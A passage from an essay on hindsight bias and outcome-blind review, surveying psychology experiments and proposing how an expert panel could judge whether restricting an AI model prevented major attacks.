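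Reassurance is probably the more common reaction. In a column published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety professionals, the columnist calls the research on this point unequivocal. That is too strong, since the same researchers showed that a different interpretation reverses the effect. The columnist compares taking precautions to snapping your fingers to keep elephants away. If you have never had a serious accident, you conclude from experience that there are no elephants. The columnist also describes safety professionals as nearly alone in seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad happens, which is hard to reconcile with the hurricane studies, where risk experts reacted much like everyone else.

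An alarming near miss can also distort judgment. Karl Halvor Teigen (1998), in *When the Unreal Is More Likely Than the Real*, studied how people judge the probability of things that almost happened. His work suggests that a vivid close call can make the harm seem more probable than it was. When a car stops a few inches from a child, the accident is easier to picture than an ordinary drive home. But how close the car came that time does not show how often cars on that street hit children.

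Time also changes how people see a near miss. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which people's concern rose after a failed terrorist attack and then declined, as it does after successful ones. Over time, people also came to think the attack had been less close to succeeding, which partly explained why they saw less risk of similar attacks. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it. Two panels with the same evidence may therefore disagree about how close a failed attack came to succeeding if one meets a month after the attack and the other two years after.

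### Which error to expect

These findings suggest that panelists will tend to underestimate the risk after a quiet period and overestimate it after a visible close call.

The evidence supports the prediction for quiet periods fairly well. People in the terror survey underestimated how afraid they had been, and people's memories of what they had expected from Y2K were biased. Pezzo and Beckstead's students judged ordinary events in their own lives, which suggests that the bias is not limited to frightening dangers. The main doubt is about its strength, because Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller effect for non-events. These studies also tested memory, so applying their results to judgments of what would have happened without a safeguard is an inference.

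The prediction for close calls fits Teigen's work and the first reactions to failed terrorist attacks, but not the participants who felt safer after reading about earlier near misses. The error depends partly on whether people see the incident as a disaster that almost happened. If they do, they are likely to overestimate the risk while the incident is fresh. If they don't, or if they have stopped thinking about it, the near miss will affect them much like a quiet period.

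In the AI example, suppose that attackers try to shut down a power grid during the restricted year and fail because one of their servers breaks down. This close call proves that the threat was serious, which a quiet year alone could not do. The risk for a similar case without a restriction is then 40% instead of 18.9%. The answer to question A is still 20%, because nobody knew about the attempt when the company made its decision.

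If the panel treats the attempt only as proof that the threat was serious, the probability that the restriction prevented a major attack also rises, from 15.8% to (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 33%. The panel should therefore give the incident considerable weight, and a panelist who counts it only as "no major attack" is ignoring the most informative event of the year. But the restriction still probably did not prevent one, which a panelist who has just heard how close the attackers came may find hard to accept.

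The cause of the escape matters more for question C than how narrow it was. If the attackers failed because the company had refused them access to the model, and they had no other way to carry out the attack, the panel has direct evidence of prevention. If they failed because a server broke down, the escape was luck and the restriction did not cause it. The two incidents could be equally frightening to read about. Tinsley and her colleagues found that people felt too safe after an escape, but they studied only lucky escapes, so those people were mistaking luck for proof that their defenses worked. A panelist who feels safer because a safeguard demonstrably stopped an attack is not making that mistake.

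## Prompting experts to consider other outcomes

When experts read that an attack failed only because a server broke down, they can easily imagine it succeeding. The file on an ordinary quiet year contains nothing to suggest a successful attack, so someone has to ask them to imagine one. Asking people how things could have gone otherwise is the remedy for hindsight bias that psychologists have recommended most often and studied most. It follows from Fischhoff's explanation that people fit the facts to the outcome they know. If he is right, asking them to explain a different outcome should make them notice facts they had overlooked.

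Simpler remedies have a poor record. Fischhoff's students tried to ignore the outcome and failed, and the procedure for restoring people's earlier point of view failed in the terror survey. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people could not compensate for such biases even after psychologists briefed them on the biases and encouraged them to try.

### Giving reasons for each outcome

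Slovic and Fischhoff tested whether considering other outcomes reduces hindsight bias in their 1977 paper on experimental surprises. Participants read about studies with two possible results, such as one in which researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical and it then became either stronger or weaker. The hindsight effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had to consider how the study could have turned out otherwise. The replication by Chen and colleagues tested only the bias, and FORRT lists no other replication, so the evidence for the bias is better than the evidence for the remedy.

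Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tried a similar prompt on neuropsychologists, who diagnose disorders of the brain. All read the same case history, which had three possible diagnoses. Some gave a probability for each diagnosis without knowing which was right. Others were told that a particular one was correct and gave the probabilities they would have given if they had been making the original diagnosis. Half of the neuropsychologists also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

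Among the clinicians who knew the answer, fewer of those who wrote reasons showed hindsight bias. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the paper's title overstates the result. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), cite the experiment as evidence that the method weakens the bias without eliminating it. Still, the experiment is closer to a panel's work than most, because the participants were professionals judging a case from their own field.

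The clinicians had to write something down for every diagnosis, including the one they believed was correct. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors wrote nothing down, and the judge's warning hardly affected them. A chair who reminds the panel to "keep an open mind about alternatives" is giving a similar warning, without asking the panel to write anything.

### Two alternatives or ten

If one reason helps a little, more reasons might be expected to help more. Sanna and colleagues tested this with the story of the British and the Gurkhas, and found the opposite. In their main experiment, 79 students read the account and some of them also read an ending, which was a British victory for half of these students and a Gurkha victory for the other half. Some then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Everyone who knew an ending estimated how likely it would have seemed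 if nobody had told them who won. The averages were:

| What the students knew and did | Probability given to the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Heard no ending | 48.3% |
| Heard an ending, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Heard an ending, listed two ways the other side could have won | 54.3% |
| Heard an ending, tried to list ten | 68.0% |

(Students who heard no ending gave a probability for one of the two sides.)

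Knowing the ending raised the estimate by 9.9 points, close to the average in Fischhoff's first experiment. Trying to list ten alternatives about doubled the gap, to 19.7 points. Few students listed all ten, and the average was 8.76.

Listing two alternatives reduced the gap by 3.9 points, to 6.0, but the reduction was not statistically significant. With about 20 students in each group, the result is compatible with any effect from making the bias about five points worse to removing it completely. The students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who heard no ending, as Sanna and colleagues emphasize, but they also did not differ significantly from those who heard an ending and listed nothing.

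An earlier experiment with 56 students also had mixed results. The students estimated the chance that the side that had supposedly lost would win. Those who heard no ending gave it 55.2%, those who listed two ways it could have won gave it 44.7%, and those who tried to list ten gave it 24.1%. The 10.5-point gap between the first two groups was not significant in so small a sample, but it is as large as the gap that knowing the ending usually produces when nothing is done to reduce the bias.

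The case against asking experts for ten alternative outcomes is therefore stronger than the case for asking for two. Neither is settled, because both experiments were small, used a single story and came from the same researchers. Other researchers need to replicate the result before anyone bases a procedure on the exact numbers.

Sanna and colleagues explain the result by how hard the task felt. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, students gave listing ten alternatives a median rating of 6 and listing two a median rating of 3. A person who struggles to think of a seventh way the Gurkhas could have won may conclude that there were few such ways and that the British were bound to win. Norbert Schwarz, one of the three researchers, had earlier found the same pattern in how people judge themselves. Those who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less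 assertive than those who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty on music playing in the background.

The hindsight experiments did not include such a test, so other explanations remain possible. The later items on a long list are usually worse than the earlier ones, and a student whose list ends with assassination attempts on the British commanders may reasonably think that the Gurkhas' chances were poor. Students who found the task harder gave higher probabilities to the reported winner, but this is partly because the group that had to list ten alternatives both found the task harder and gave higher probabilities.

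The kind of alternative may matter as well as the number. One student wrote: "If the army was reinforced with more fighters they could have won." The student changed the situation instead of finding another ending for it, which implies that the army was going to lose without reinforcements. This could do harm, because, as *Twisted pair* (Roese, 2004), a chapter on how counterfactual thinking relates to hindsight bias, suggests, a counterfactual that gives a satisfying explanation of an event can make the event seem more inevitable.

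This is a danger for the panel in the AI example. A panelist asked how the year could have ended in an attack might write that one would have happened if some large criminal group had taken an interest in the model. Although phrased as an alternative, this answer explains the quiet year by the absence of such a group. It would be better to ask, "On the facts known at the planned release date, how could free release have led to a major attack?" The panelist then has to start from what people knew at the time, when it was uncertain who was interested.

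### What the question seems to ask for

People may also give a hindsight judgment because they think the questioner wants one. When an experimenter announces the outcome and then asks for a probability, it is natural to assume that the outcome matters for the answer. In an online experiment, 90 students at Heidelberg University read an explanation of how foresight and hindsight judgments typically differ, then judged stories like the one about the hurricane, each with two possible outcomes.

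Each student read one story with its outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they gave the true outcome a probability of 58.9%. They then read the same story without the outcome and were asked not to use anything they had learned on the previous page. The average fell to 49.2%, about the same as the 49.8% that students gave when they had never seen the outcome. Students read another story in the reverse order, and the average rose from 49.8% to 62.8% once they saw the outcome.

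This suggests that people who know an outcome can still give an answer unaffected by it if the question clearly asks for one. But the result may be weak evidence of that ability. When a story has two possible endings, a student who has no idea which is more likely will say 50%, and so will one who only wants to seem uninfluenced. Either kind of answer would produce an average near 49%. A panelist can't simply answer 50%, because the evidence available to the AI company may have clearly favored one outcome, and the difficult part is judging how strongly it did.

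In the same experiment, 64 of the students judged the stories again two weeks later, with instructions to answer as if they did not know the outcomes. They gave 54.2% for stories they had last judged without the outcome, and 63.2% for stories they had last judged with it. The students had originally judged the second group of stories before seeing any outcome, so they seem to have gone back to their most recent answer rather than the opinion they held before they knew.

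A panel that meets several times could run into this problem. If members discuss why no attack came and then state their probabilities, they may carry those probabilities into the next meeting. It would be safer for them to write down their answers to question A, the risk without the response, before that discussion. The answer sheet should describe the situation at the planned release date and leave out how the year ended.

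### When alternatives add up to too much

Prompting experts to consider other outcomes can also shift their judgments too far. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for thirteen days, until the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow used this crisis to test foreign-policy experts in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked the experts how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at different points in the crisis.

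Some experts considered the more violent endings as a single possibility. Others unpacked them, splitting them into specific ways they could happen before giving probabilities. These experts considered separately where the fighting might have taken place, how many people might have died, and whether either side would have used nuclear weapons. They judged the violent endings more probable in total than the first group did. Their estimates for peace and violence added up to more than 100%, which is impossible because the crisis could end only one way.

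Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) had provided a theory for this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which Tversky and Koehler call its support, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. A general description usually brings to mind less evidence than its parts do when someone spells them out, because people overlook some of the parts and give others less weight than they would if somebody mentioned them.

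In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a person who had died in the United States had died of natural causes, and their average was 58%. Other students estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and those averages added up to 73%. Both groups were judging the same deaths, so facts about mortality can't explain the difference.

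According to the theory, people's probabilities for two possibilities, such as "an attack" and "no attack", will total 100%. With three or more, the total will exceed 100%, because people asked about one specific possibility at a time lump the others together and give each one slightly too much probability.

### Rescaling a panelist's numbers

Suppose a panelist in the AI example puts the risk of a major attack without the restriction at 20%, and the probability of no major attack at 80%. The chair then asks her to give separate probabilities for the kinds of target that the year's first major attack might have hit. These are her answers (invented for illustration), together with the same answers divided by their total:

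| What would have happened under free release | Her answer | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| First major attack on a hospital | 12% | 10.4% |
| First major attack on a bank | 9% | 7.8% |
| First major attack on a power grid | 6% | 5.2% |
| First major attack on any other target | 8% | 7.0% |
| No major attack | 80% | 69.6% |
| Total | 115% | 100% |

The four kinds of attack now add up to 35% instead of 20%, and the whole list adds up to 115%. Dividing each answer by 1.15 brings the total back to 100% and gives a 30.4% risk of attack.

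The word "first" is necessary here because a hospital and a bank could both be attacked in the same year. Without it, the categories would overlap, and a total above 100% would not be a mistake. A chair should rule out overlap before telling a panelist that her numbers are inconsistent.

Rescaling makes the numbers consistent, but it does not remove the effect of the prompt. The risk without the restriction is now 30.4%, about 1.5 times the 20% she gave before, and this affects question C. With a 5% risk under the restriction, the formula given earlier now puts the probability of prevention at 26.8%, up from 15.8%. Part of that increase comes from unpacking one risk and not the other. If she also splits the risk under the restriction by target, and its odds rise by the same factor, that risk rises from 5% to 8.4% and the probability of prevention is 24.0%.

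Her estimate went up because she considered attacks in detail but the quiet year only as a whole. She could unpack the quiet year too: no group with the necessary skill was interested, attackers tried the model and found it no better than the tools they had, or defenders repaired the flaws in time. If those possibilities increased the support for a quiet year by the same proportion as the list of targets increased the support for an attack, the formula would bring her back to 20%. In practice the two increases will differ, and some of the difference may reflect things she had overlooked.

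So it's unclear whether 20% or 30.4% is the better answer. The 20% may be too low because of hindsight bias, in which case the list of targets corrected some of that bias. The higher figure may instead be an effect of the list's length. The results from Tetlock and Lebow's experts are uncertain in the same way. A total above 100% means that at least one of their estimates was too high, but we can't tell which one, because nobody had asked the same experts for probabilities in October 1962. Unpacking the violent endings may have brought the experts' estimates closer to the real danger of the crisis or moved them further from it.

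Unpacking can also be a problem if ten panelists each write two alternatives, so that nobody has to struggle to think of ten. If the chair then reads out all twenty ways an attack might have happened, the panel has unpacked the attack more thoroughly than any of these experiments did, and its estimates may rise sharply. The chair should merge the suggestions into three or four categories and prepare a list of about the same length for the quiet year.

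### Experts who have a theory to protect

Experts respond to prompts differently because many of them already have a theory about how the world works. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock presented professional observers of world politics with close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly went another way, such as that a small change in October 1962 would have led to nuclear war. He also measured how strongly each person preferred simple explanations and settled answers.

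The experts tended to reject close calls that threatened their preferred account of the past, especially if they scored high on the measure. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably deter war would tend to reject the claim that deterrence almost failed. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defense. Tetlock and Lebow found the same resistance among experts who believed in covering laws, general rules meant to explain many historical events. One such rule is that states always combine against a power that threatens to dominate them.

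In another part of the 1998 research, Tetlock returned to experts whose forecasts had turned out to be wrong. Those who strongly preferred simple and settled answers were especially willing to accept close calls when these rescued their forecasts. They argued that the event they had predicted had nearly happened, so they had been "almost right". The same people were strict about alternatives in the other case.

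A panel on AI misuse would include people with similar commitments. One panelist may believe that attackers who can't get one tool will always find another, so no scenario in which free release leads to an attack could convince her that the restriction mattered. Another may have publicly predicted a wave of AI attacks, and he will readily believe that one nearly happened. Asking them to list alternatives will not bring their views closer together, because each can already explain why the other's alternatives don't count.

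Experts with theories may still be right. Tetlock noted that people can put very different values on the willingness to entertain close calls. If attackers have plenty of equally good tools, the first panelist is correct to dismiss the alternatives, and a colleague who finds them all plausible is gullible. In a later book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts who distrust grand theories were generally better forecasters, but that imagining different futures for a country misled them more than it misled their stubborn colleagues. The exercises led them to assign too much probability to too many possibilities.

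A government therefore can't solve the problem by choosing only open-minded panelists, because they are the most likely to overestimate a danger when somebody describes it in detail. Experts with a firm theory are the most likely to make up their minds before looking at the case. A mixed panel is better than a uniform one of either kind, provided that the report shows each member's estimate, since an average of 5% and 60% would look like moderate agreement.

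The government could also ask each candidate, before they see the file, to write down any general rule they expect to rely on and what evidence would count against it. The panelist who believes that attackers always find another tool might answer that a group that tried to get the model, failed, and gave up would count against her rule. If the file describes such a group, the others can hold her to that answer. A candidate who can't think of any evidence that would count would be more useful to the panel as a witness than as a member, because no file could change that candidate's theory.

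A panel should not exclude experts for having publicly forecast the year's events, since that would rule out many of the people who know the subject best. But it should record their forecasts, because a panelist who predicted an attack and one who called the warning exaggerated both have something to gain from the verdict.

### What to ask a panel

Most of these results come from small experiments, and none tested a panel judging whether a safeguard had worked. They still favor some ways of asking over others. For the AI example, a chair could proceed as follows:

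1. Each panelist writes down, alone, the probability of a major attack within a year of free release, judged on what people knew at the planned release date.
2. Each panelist then writes two ways in which free release could have led to a major attack and two ways in which the year could have stayed quiet. All of them must start from the facts known at that date.
3. The chair merges these into three or four kinds of attack and about as many kinds of quiet year, none of which overlap, and adds "any other" to each list.
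4. Each panelist gives a probability for every item on both lists and adds them up. If the total isn't 100%, the panelist revises the numbers, or the chair rescales them.
5. Panelists repeat the exercise for the year as it would have looked under the restriction, using the same lists.

None of these experiments supports asking for more than two alternatives, and the clinicians gave only one reason for each diagnosis. A panelist who can think of only one alternative should stop there. The chair might also mention that most people find it difficult to think of alternatives. If Sanna and colleagues are right about the cause, this could keep panelists from treating their own difficulty as evidence, as the background music did for the people rating their assertiveness. Nobody seems to have tried this on hindsight bias, though.

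The check on the total catches probabilities that cannot all be true, but a panelist can pass it with badly distorted numbers, so comparing the answers to steps 1 and 4 is more informative. If a panelist says 20% for an attack as a whole and 22% after splitting it up, the wording made little difference. If the second answer is 35%, she should say which possibility she had overlooked. If she can name one that the company's own staff could have seen at the time, she has a reason for the higher figure. If she can't, the panel should report both figures as a range, since the evidence doesn't favor either.

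## Withholding the outcome and using forecasts made beforehand

All of these steps still rely on panelists who know how the year ended to reason as if they did not. A government can avoid this by asking people who don't know the outcome, or by using forecasts that experts recorded beforehand. If neither is possible, it can organize the panel so that one person's error matters less, or check particular claims of success against the records.

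### A file that stops at the decision date

An outcome-blind panel judges a past situation without knowing how it ended. In the AI example, its members would get the company's test results, internal messages and outside advice up to the planned release date, and nothing later. They would estimate the risk of a major attack with and without the restriction (the estimate without it answers question A) and say whether restricting the model was a good decision (question B). The file can also leave out what the company chose. The panelists then say what they would have done, and staff compare their answers with the company's decision.

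A panel that hasn't been told the year was quiet can't answer question C, which depends on that fact, but it can estimate the risks needed to answer it. Someone who knows the year was quiet can then apply the formula given earlier. If the panel puts the risk at 20% without the restriction and 5% with it, the probability of prevention is 15.8%.

Hospitals routinely ask clinicians to grade the care of past patients from their notes. *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians' assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019) tested whether knowing the outcome affects such grades. It gave 93 clinicians three short cases and randomly varied whether they read that the patient had recovered fully or had died shortly after going home. The clinicians then scored the care before discharge from 1 to 5. For a patient with a swollen leg, they scored it as good when the patient recovered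 and poor when the patient died the next day. For a patient with a headache, they scored it as adequate when the patient recovered and poor when the patient died. The outcome made no clear difference for a patient with chest pain. Senior clinicians were as influenced by the outcome as junior ones.

Every clinician in that experiment read an outcome, so it doesn't show how reviewers who didn't know the outcome would have scored the care. The Dutch study by Plaum and colleagues included physicians who read no outcome, and it showed that both good and bad outcomes can distort ratings. A hospital that withholds the outcome only when the patient died would therefore still get distorted reviews. Banham-Hall and Stevens similarly argue that reviewers who are lenient when a patient survives may miss errors that the hospital could learn from.

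Withholding the outcome won't make reviewers agree, either. In *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a St Emlyn's commentary on the experiment, Simon Carley notes that each case drew the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. He cautions that the study was small and took place at one center, and that its method of recruitment was unclear. If reviewers who don't know the outcome differ this much, a panel of three could reach almost any verdict depending on who is on it.

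Knowing the ending also affects how reviewers look for bias in the original decision. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave physicians eight ambiguous cases and asked which cognitive biases they could see in the diagnosis. The physicians disagreed about which biases were present, and they reported twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

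### Trials in two parts

Courts can withhold part of the outcome by splitting a trial. The jury first hears only the evidence about what the defendant did and decides whether the defendant is liable. It hears about the extent of the damage only if it finds the defendant liable. US federal judges have had the power to split trials since 1938, but they seldom use it. According to *Bifurcation Unbound* (Gensler, 2000), most judges have followed an official note from 1966 that advised against splitting trials routinely. Critics argue that split trials favor defendants, weaken the jury and make the proceedings sterile. Supporters have mostly argued that they save time, about 20% according to a study of Chicago's federal courts.

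Matt Groebe, then a doctoral student in psychology, tested whether a split trial also reduces hindsight bias. He describes his experiments in The Jury Expert, a trade magazine. He adapted the drawbridge case that Kamin and Rachlinski had used and gave college students one of three transcripts:

| What the students read | Students who decided against the city |
|---|---|
| A hearing before any flood, on whether to require a bridge operator | 41% |
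| A split trial, with no details of the damage | 54% |
| An ordinary trial, with full details of the damage | 95% |

Groebe's conclusion that splitting the trial eliminated hindsight bias is too strong. He bases it on the lack of a statistically significant difference between 41% and 54%, but he does not report how many students were in each group, and a small experiment could miss a real difference of 13 points. The students' estimates of how likely a flood had been did not differ significantly among the three groups either. So the details of the damage seem to have changed the students' verdicts without changing their probability estimates, which looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias.

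The jurors in the split trial still knew that a flood had happened, so what they imagined about it could affect their verdicts. In a second experiment, all the students read the split-trial transcript. Some first read about a flood with minimal damage and then described the most likely damage to the plaintiff's shop. Others first read about severe floods in Nashville and described the worst possible damage. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, and in the second, 76% did. Withholding the details may therefore help less when jurors imagine severe damage.

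A panel could follow the same order, hearing the evidence up to the release date and submitting its answers to A and B before anyone presented the events of the year.

### When everyone knows the ending

Jurors know that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. Experts on an AI misuse panel have the reverse problem, because they know there was no major attack on hospitals or power grids. Anyone qualified to judge the model would have heard about one.

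For less famous cases, a government can make the outcome harder to guess by mixing cases that ended differently. Reviewers who only receive the files of patients who died know how each case ended before they open the file. Adding files of patients who survived removes that clue. A government could likewise give a panel several old warnings about industrial software, some followed by harm and some not, with the company names removed. This would work for obscure warnings, but not for a model that was in the news for a year.

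The file can also reveal the outcome. Meuer (2022) reports that hindsight bias appears even in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles, and that reading a biased account can create or increase the bias in readers. A summary written after the quiet year is therefore unsuitable for a blind panel, even if it never mentions how the year ended. The file should contain only documents from before the release date.

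Whoever selects these documents will probably know the outcome, and after a quiet year the reassuring memos may look like the relevant ones. A fixed rule is safer, such as including everything the company's risk team received or wrote in the last 60 days. A long file can still be a problem if the reviewers know the outcome. Plaum and colleagues warn that more detail may increase hindsight bias, because clinicians can search it for signs that confirm what happened.

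Panelists who don't know the outcome may still show hindsight bias. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) found in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* that learning about related cases can be enough to produce it, and the later experiment on countries' populations showed the same effect. Someone who has never heard of the company's model but knows that several similar models caused no trouble might also be biased.

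### Showing the outcome to half of the panel

If a government can find experts who don't know the outcome, it can also measure how knowing it affects their judgment. It randomly splits the panel in half and gives everyone the same file, but one half's copy has an extra sentence saying how the year ended. Panelists answer question A without talking to the other half. The difference between the two halves' average answers estimates the influence of knowing the outcome. This applies Fischhoff's 1975 design to a working panel.

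Knowing the outcome can change judgments substantially. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999), people eligible for jury service watched a video about a railroad that had been ordered to stop using a hazardous section of track. According to The Jury Expert, people who judged the case as it stood before any accident put the probability of one at 34% on average, and 33% thought the railroad should stop. People who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxic material put the probability at 59%, and 67% judged the railroad negligent.

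The same experts can also judge one case without knowing the outcome and another knowing it. Millan, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events*, asked 113 anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists to give probabilities for three possible causes of each of two emergencies during surgery, one with low blood pressure and one with low oxygen. Participants judged one emergency without knowing the answer. For the other, the opening sentence named one of the three causes as the diagnosis. Naming a cause made participants more likely to give it a higher probability, by factors of 1.78 to 3.72 for the four causes that the abstract lists.

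Researchers can also compare several endings. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022), Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues showed groups of doctors the same case, based on a real homicide investigation, but ended it in suicide, in homicide or without any adverse incident. A government panel can't do this, because the government would have to lie to some of its own experts.

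The gap between the two halves includes any justified effect of the outcome on people's answers, as well as bias. If the file is complete, a quiet year with a decent safeguard in place justifies almost no change, so a drop from 20% in the blind half to 11% in the informed half would be nearly all bias. If the file is thin, Hedden's argument applies, and some of the gap may come from panelists sensibly using the outcome to infer what the file leaves out.

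Most panels are also too small for this. Suppose ten panelists split into two halves of five, and individual answers typically vary by about 15 percentage points. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so chance could easily produce the drop from 20% to 11%. A panel would need about 100 people in each half to detect an effect of average size (d = 0.39) four times out of five.

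To measure the bias, a government that runs many panels could pool the gaps from all of them, or have each panelist judge several cases, half with the outcome and half without. Splitting a single panel can still protect the report from the bias, though it isn't useful for measuring it. The report can take its answers to A and B from the blind half alone and show the other half's answers beside them.

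### Forecasts written down in advance

For a famous case, the government can get foresight judgments only if somebody asked for them at the time. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) mention the same difficulty in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a system that makes forecasts with language models. To compare such a system with skilled human forecasters, researchers need human forecasts collected while the questions were still open.

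In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect forecasts before a study's results are available. Experts read a description of the study and predict what it will find, so everyone can later compare the results with those predictions. Readers then can't dismiss a surprising result as something they knew all along, and a finding of no effect becomes more interesting if most experts had predicted an effect. Researchers can also collect predictions for several possible experiments and use them to decide which one to run.

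A company or government would need conditional forecasts, which are probabilities stated in advance for each of two or more courses of action. Shortly before the planned release date, it would ask outside experts for the probability of a major attack within a year if the company released the model freely, and the probability if the company restricted it. It would define "major attack" and "restricted" in writing and store the answers where nobody could change them. A year later, staff could put the two figures into the formula for the probability of prevention.

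Forecasters can read more into the condition than the question intends. Suppose the company is still waiting for its last test results, which are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. The risk under free release is 32% if they are alarming and 8% if reassuring, or 20% overall. The company has an 80% chance of restricting the model after alarming results and a 20% chance after reassuring ones.

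A careful forecaster asked about the risk "if the company releases the model freely" will infer that the results were probably reassuring, and the correct answer is 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 8%, or 12.8%. But if the company restricts the model, the results were probably alarming, and the risk it avoided was 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 8%, or 27.2%. A panel that later used 12.8% as the avoided risk would understate it by more than half. Records of other companies' models can mislead a panel for the same reason.

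The best remedy is to wait for the last test results and show them to the forecasters. If that is impossible, the question writer can ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss will decide whether the company restricts the model. They then learn nothing about the results from the condition, and the answer is 20%.

Advance forecasts have other limits. Someone has to expect a later review and pay for the forecasts before any dispute. Forecasters who know that a panel will read their answers may also exaggerate the danger, since people will blame them more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never came. Events during the year can show whether the forecasts for the company's actual choice were reasonable, at least over many such cases, but not whether the forecasts for the choice it rejected were.

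### Does recording a prediction protect the person who made it?

Scientists who preregister a study file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. Supporters have argued that this protects researchers from hindsight bias about their own findings. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* by asking 351 conference poster presenters how expected their results seemed. Rubin reports that the answers were unrelated to whether the presenters had preregistered (r = −0.01).

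With 351 people in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.09. If about half of the presenters had preregistered, and preregistration removed a hindsight bias of average size, the correlation would be around −0.19, which is outside that interval. This is evidence against the idea that preregistering a prediction makes the result seem much less obvious afterwards.

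The project is weaker evidence about hindsight bias itself. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, a summary of the project by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, states that preregistration was unrelated to the bias, but the study measured how expected results seemed after the presenters knew them. Without an earlier rating, we can't tell whether a presenter who calls a result expected is biased or really did expect it. The presenters also chose whether to preregister. Researchers may preregister more often when they have a firm hypothesis, and their results would then really be more expected, which could hide a protective effect.

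The study also does not test how a panel would use advance forecasts. A preregistration usually contains a hypothesis without a probability, and the presenters rated their results from memory. People who forecast events around President Nixon's trips had written down their probabilities and still misremembered them. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the error because they had the original answers. An advance forecast is useful to a panel for the same reason, even if the forecaster sincerely remembers it differently.

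Studies of whether preregistration changes what researchers publish have also had mixed results. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) found that 16% of the results in preregistered parapsychology studies were statistically significant, compared with 46.6% in studies without preregistration. But in *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. A panel should not assume that recording a forecast is enough to hold people to it, because somebody still has to compare the record with what they say now.

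### Counting extinctions that did not happen

Often nobody recorded a forecast, and everyone qualified to judge knows the outcome. Conservation biologists had this problem when they tried to estimate how many species would have died out without their efforts. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, used a Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own.

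The researchers began with every bird and mammal species and narrowed the list to those that could plausibly have died out without help. For each of these, they compiled the same kinds of information, such as population size, trends, threats and conservation measures. Then 28 evaluators for birds and 26 for mammals, working alone and anonymously, estimated the probability that each species would have disappeared from the wild by 2020 if all conservation action had stopped in 1993. Each evaluator gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.

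The organizers sent round the median answers and the degree of agreement. The evaluators discussed each species on conference calls and could then change their figures, again alone and anonymously. These are the numbers of species at each stage:

| Stage | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered or endangered, with fewer than 250 mature individuals at some point since 1993 | 368 | 263 |
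| Also under continuing threat and receiving conservation action | 48 | 25 |
| Remaining after species experts reviewed the information | 39 | 21 |
| Final median best estimate of 90% or more | 15 | 4 |
| Final median best estimate above 50% but below 90% | 11 | 9 |
| Extinct in the wild and surviving in captivity, counted as 100% | 6 | 3 |
| Extinctions prevented, 1993–2020 | 21–32 | 7–16 |

The lower end of each range counts only species with a median of at least 90%, plus those surviving in captivity. The upper end adds species with a median above 50%. Together the ranges give 28 to 48 prevented extinctions, compared with 15 confirmed or strongly suspected extinctions in the same period. By these estimates, there would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as many extinctions without conservation.

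This range is not a confidence interval. Its lower end counts only the clearest cases. Adding up the median probabilities for all the candidates gives 48.8 species, the average implied by the evaluators' own figures, which is slightly above the top of the range. In a related criticism, *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the estimate almost certainly too low, because conservation also saves species long before they come so close to dying out.

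A panel on AI safeguards could copy several features of this procedure. It specifies what stops in the comparison world and when. The date matters a great deal, because when evaluators supposed action had stopped in 2010 instead of 1993, the range for mammals fell from 7–16 to 2–7. Everyone answers anonymously, which keeps senior experts from setting the figure. The procedure also reports disagreement. Among the 39 species with medians above 50%, agreement was high for 22 and medium for 17.

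But the evaluators all knew which species had survived, and the Delphi method doesn't hide that. Hindsight bias would make survival seem more certain than it was and lower their estimates. Other influences could have the opposite effect. All the evaluators were coauthors of the paper, and many work for conservation organizations. They also read the main arguments that each species would have died out without help, while the paper mentions no matching list of reasons why it might have survived. As with the list of possible attacks in the AI example, describing one side in more detail may have raised the estimates.

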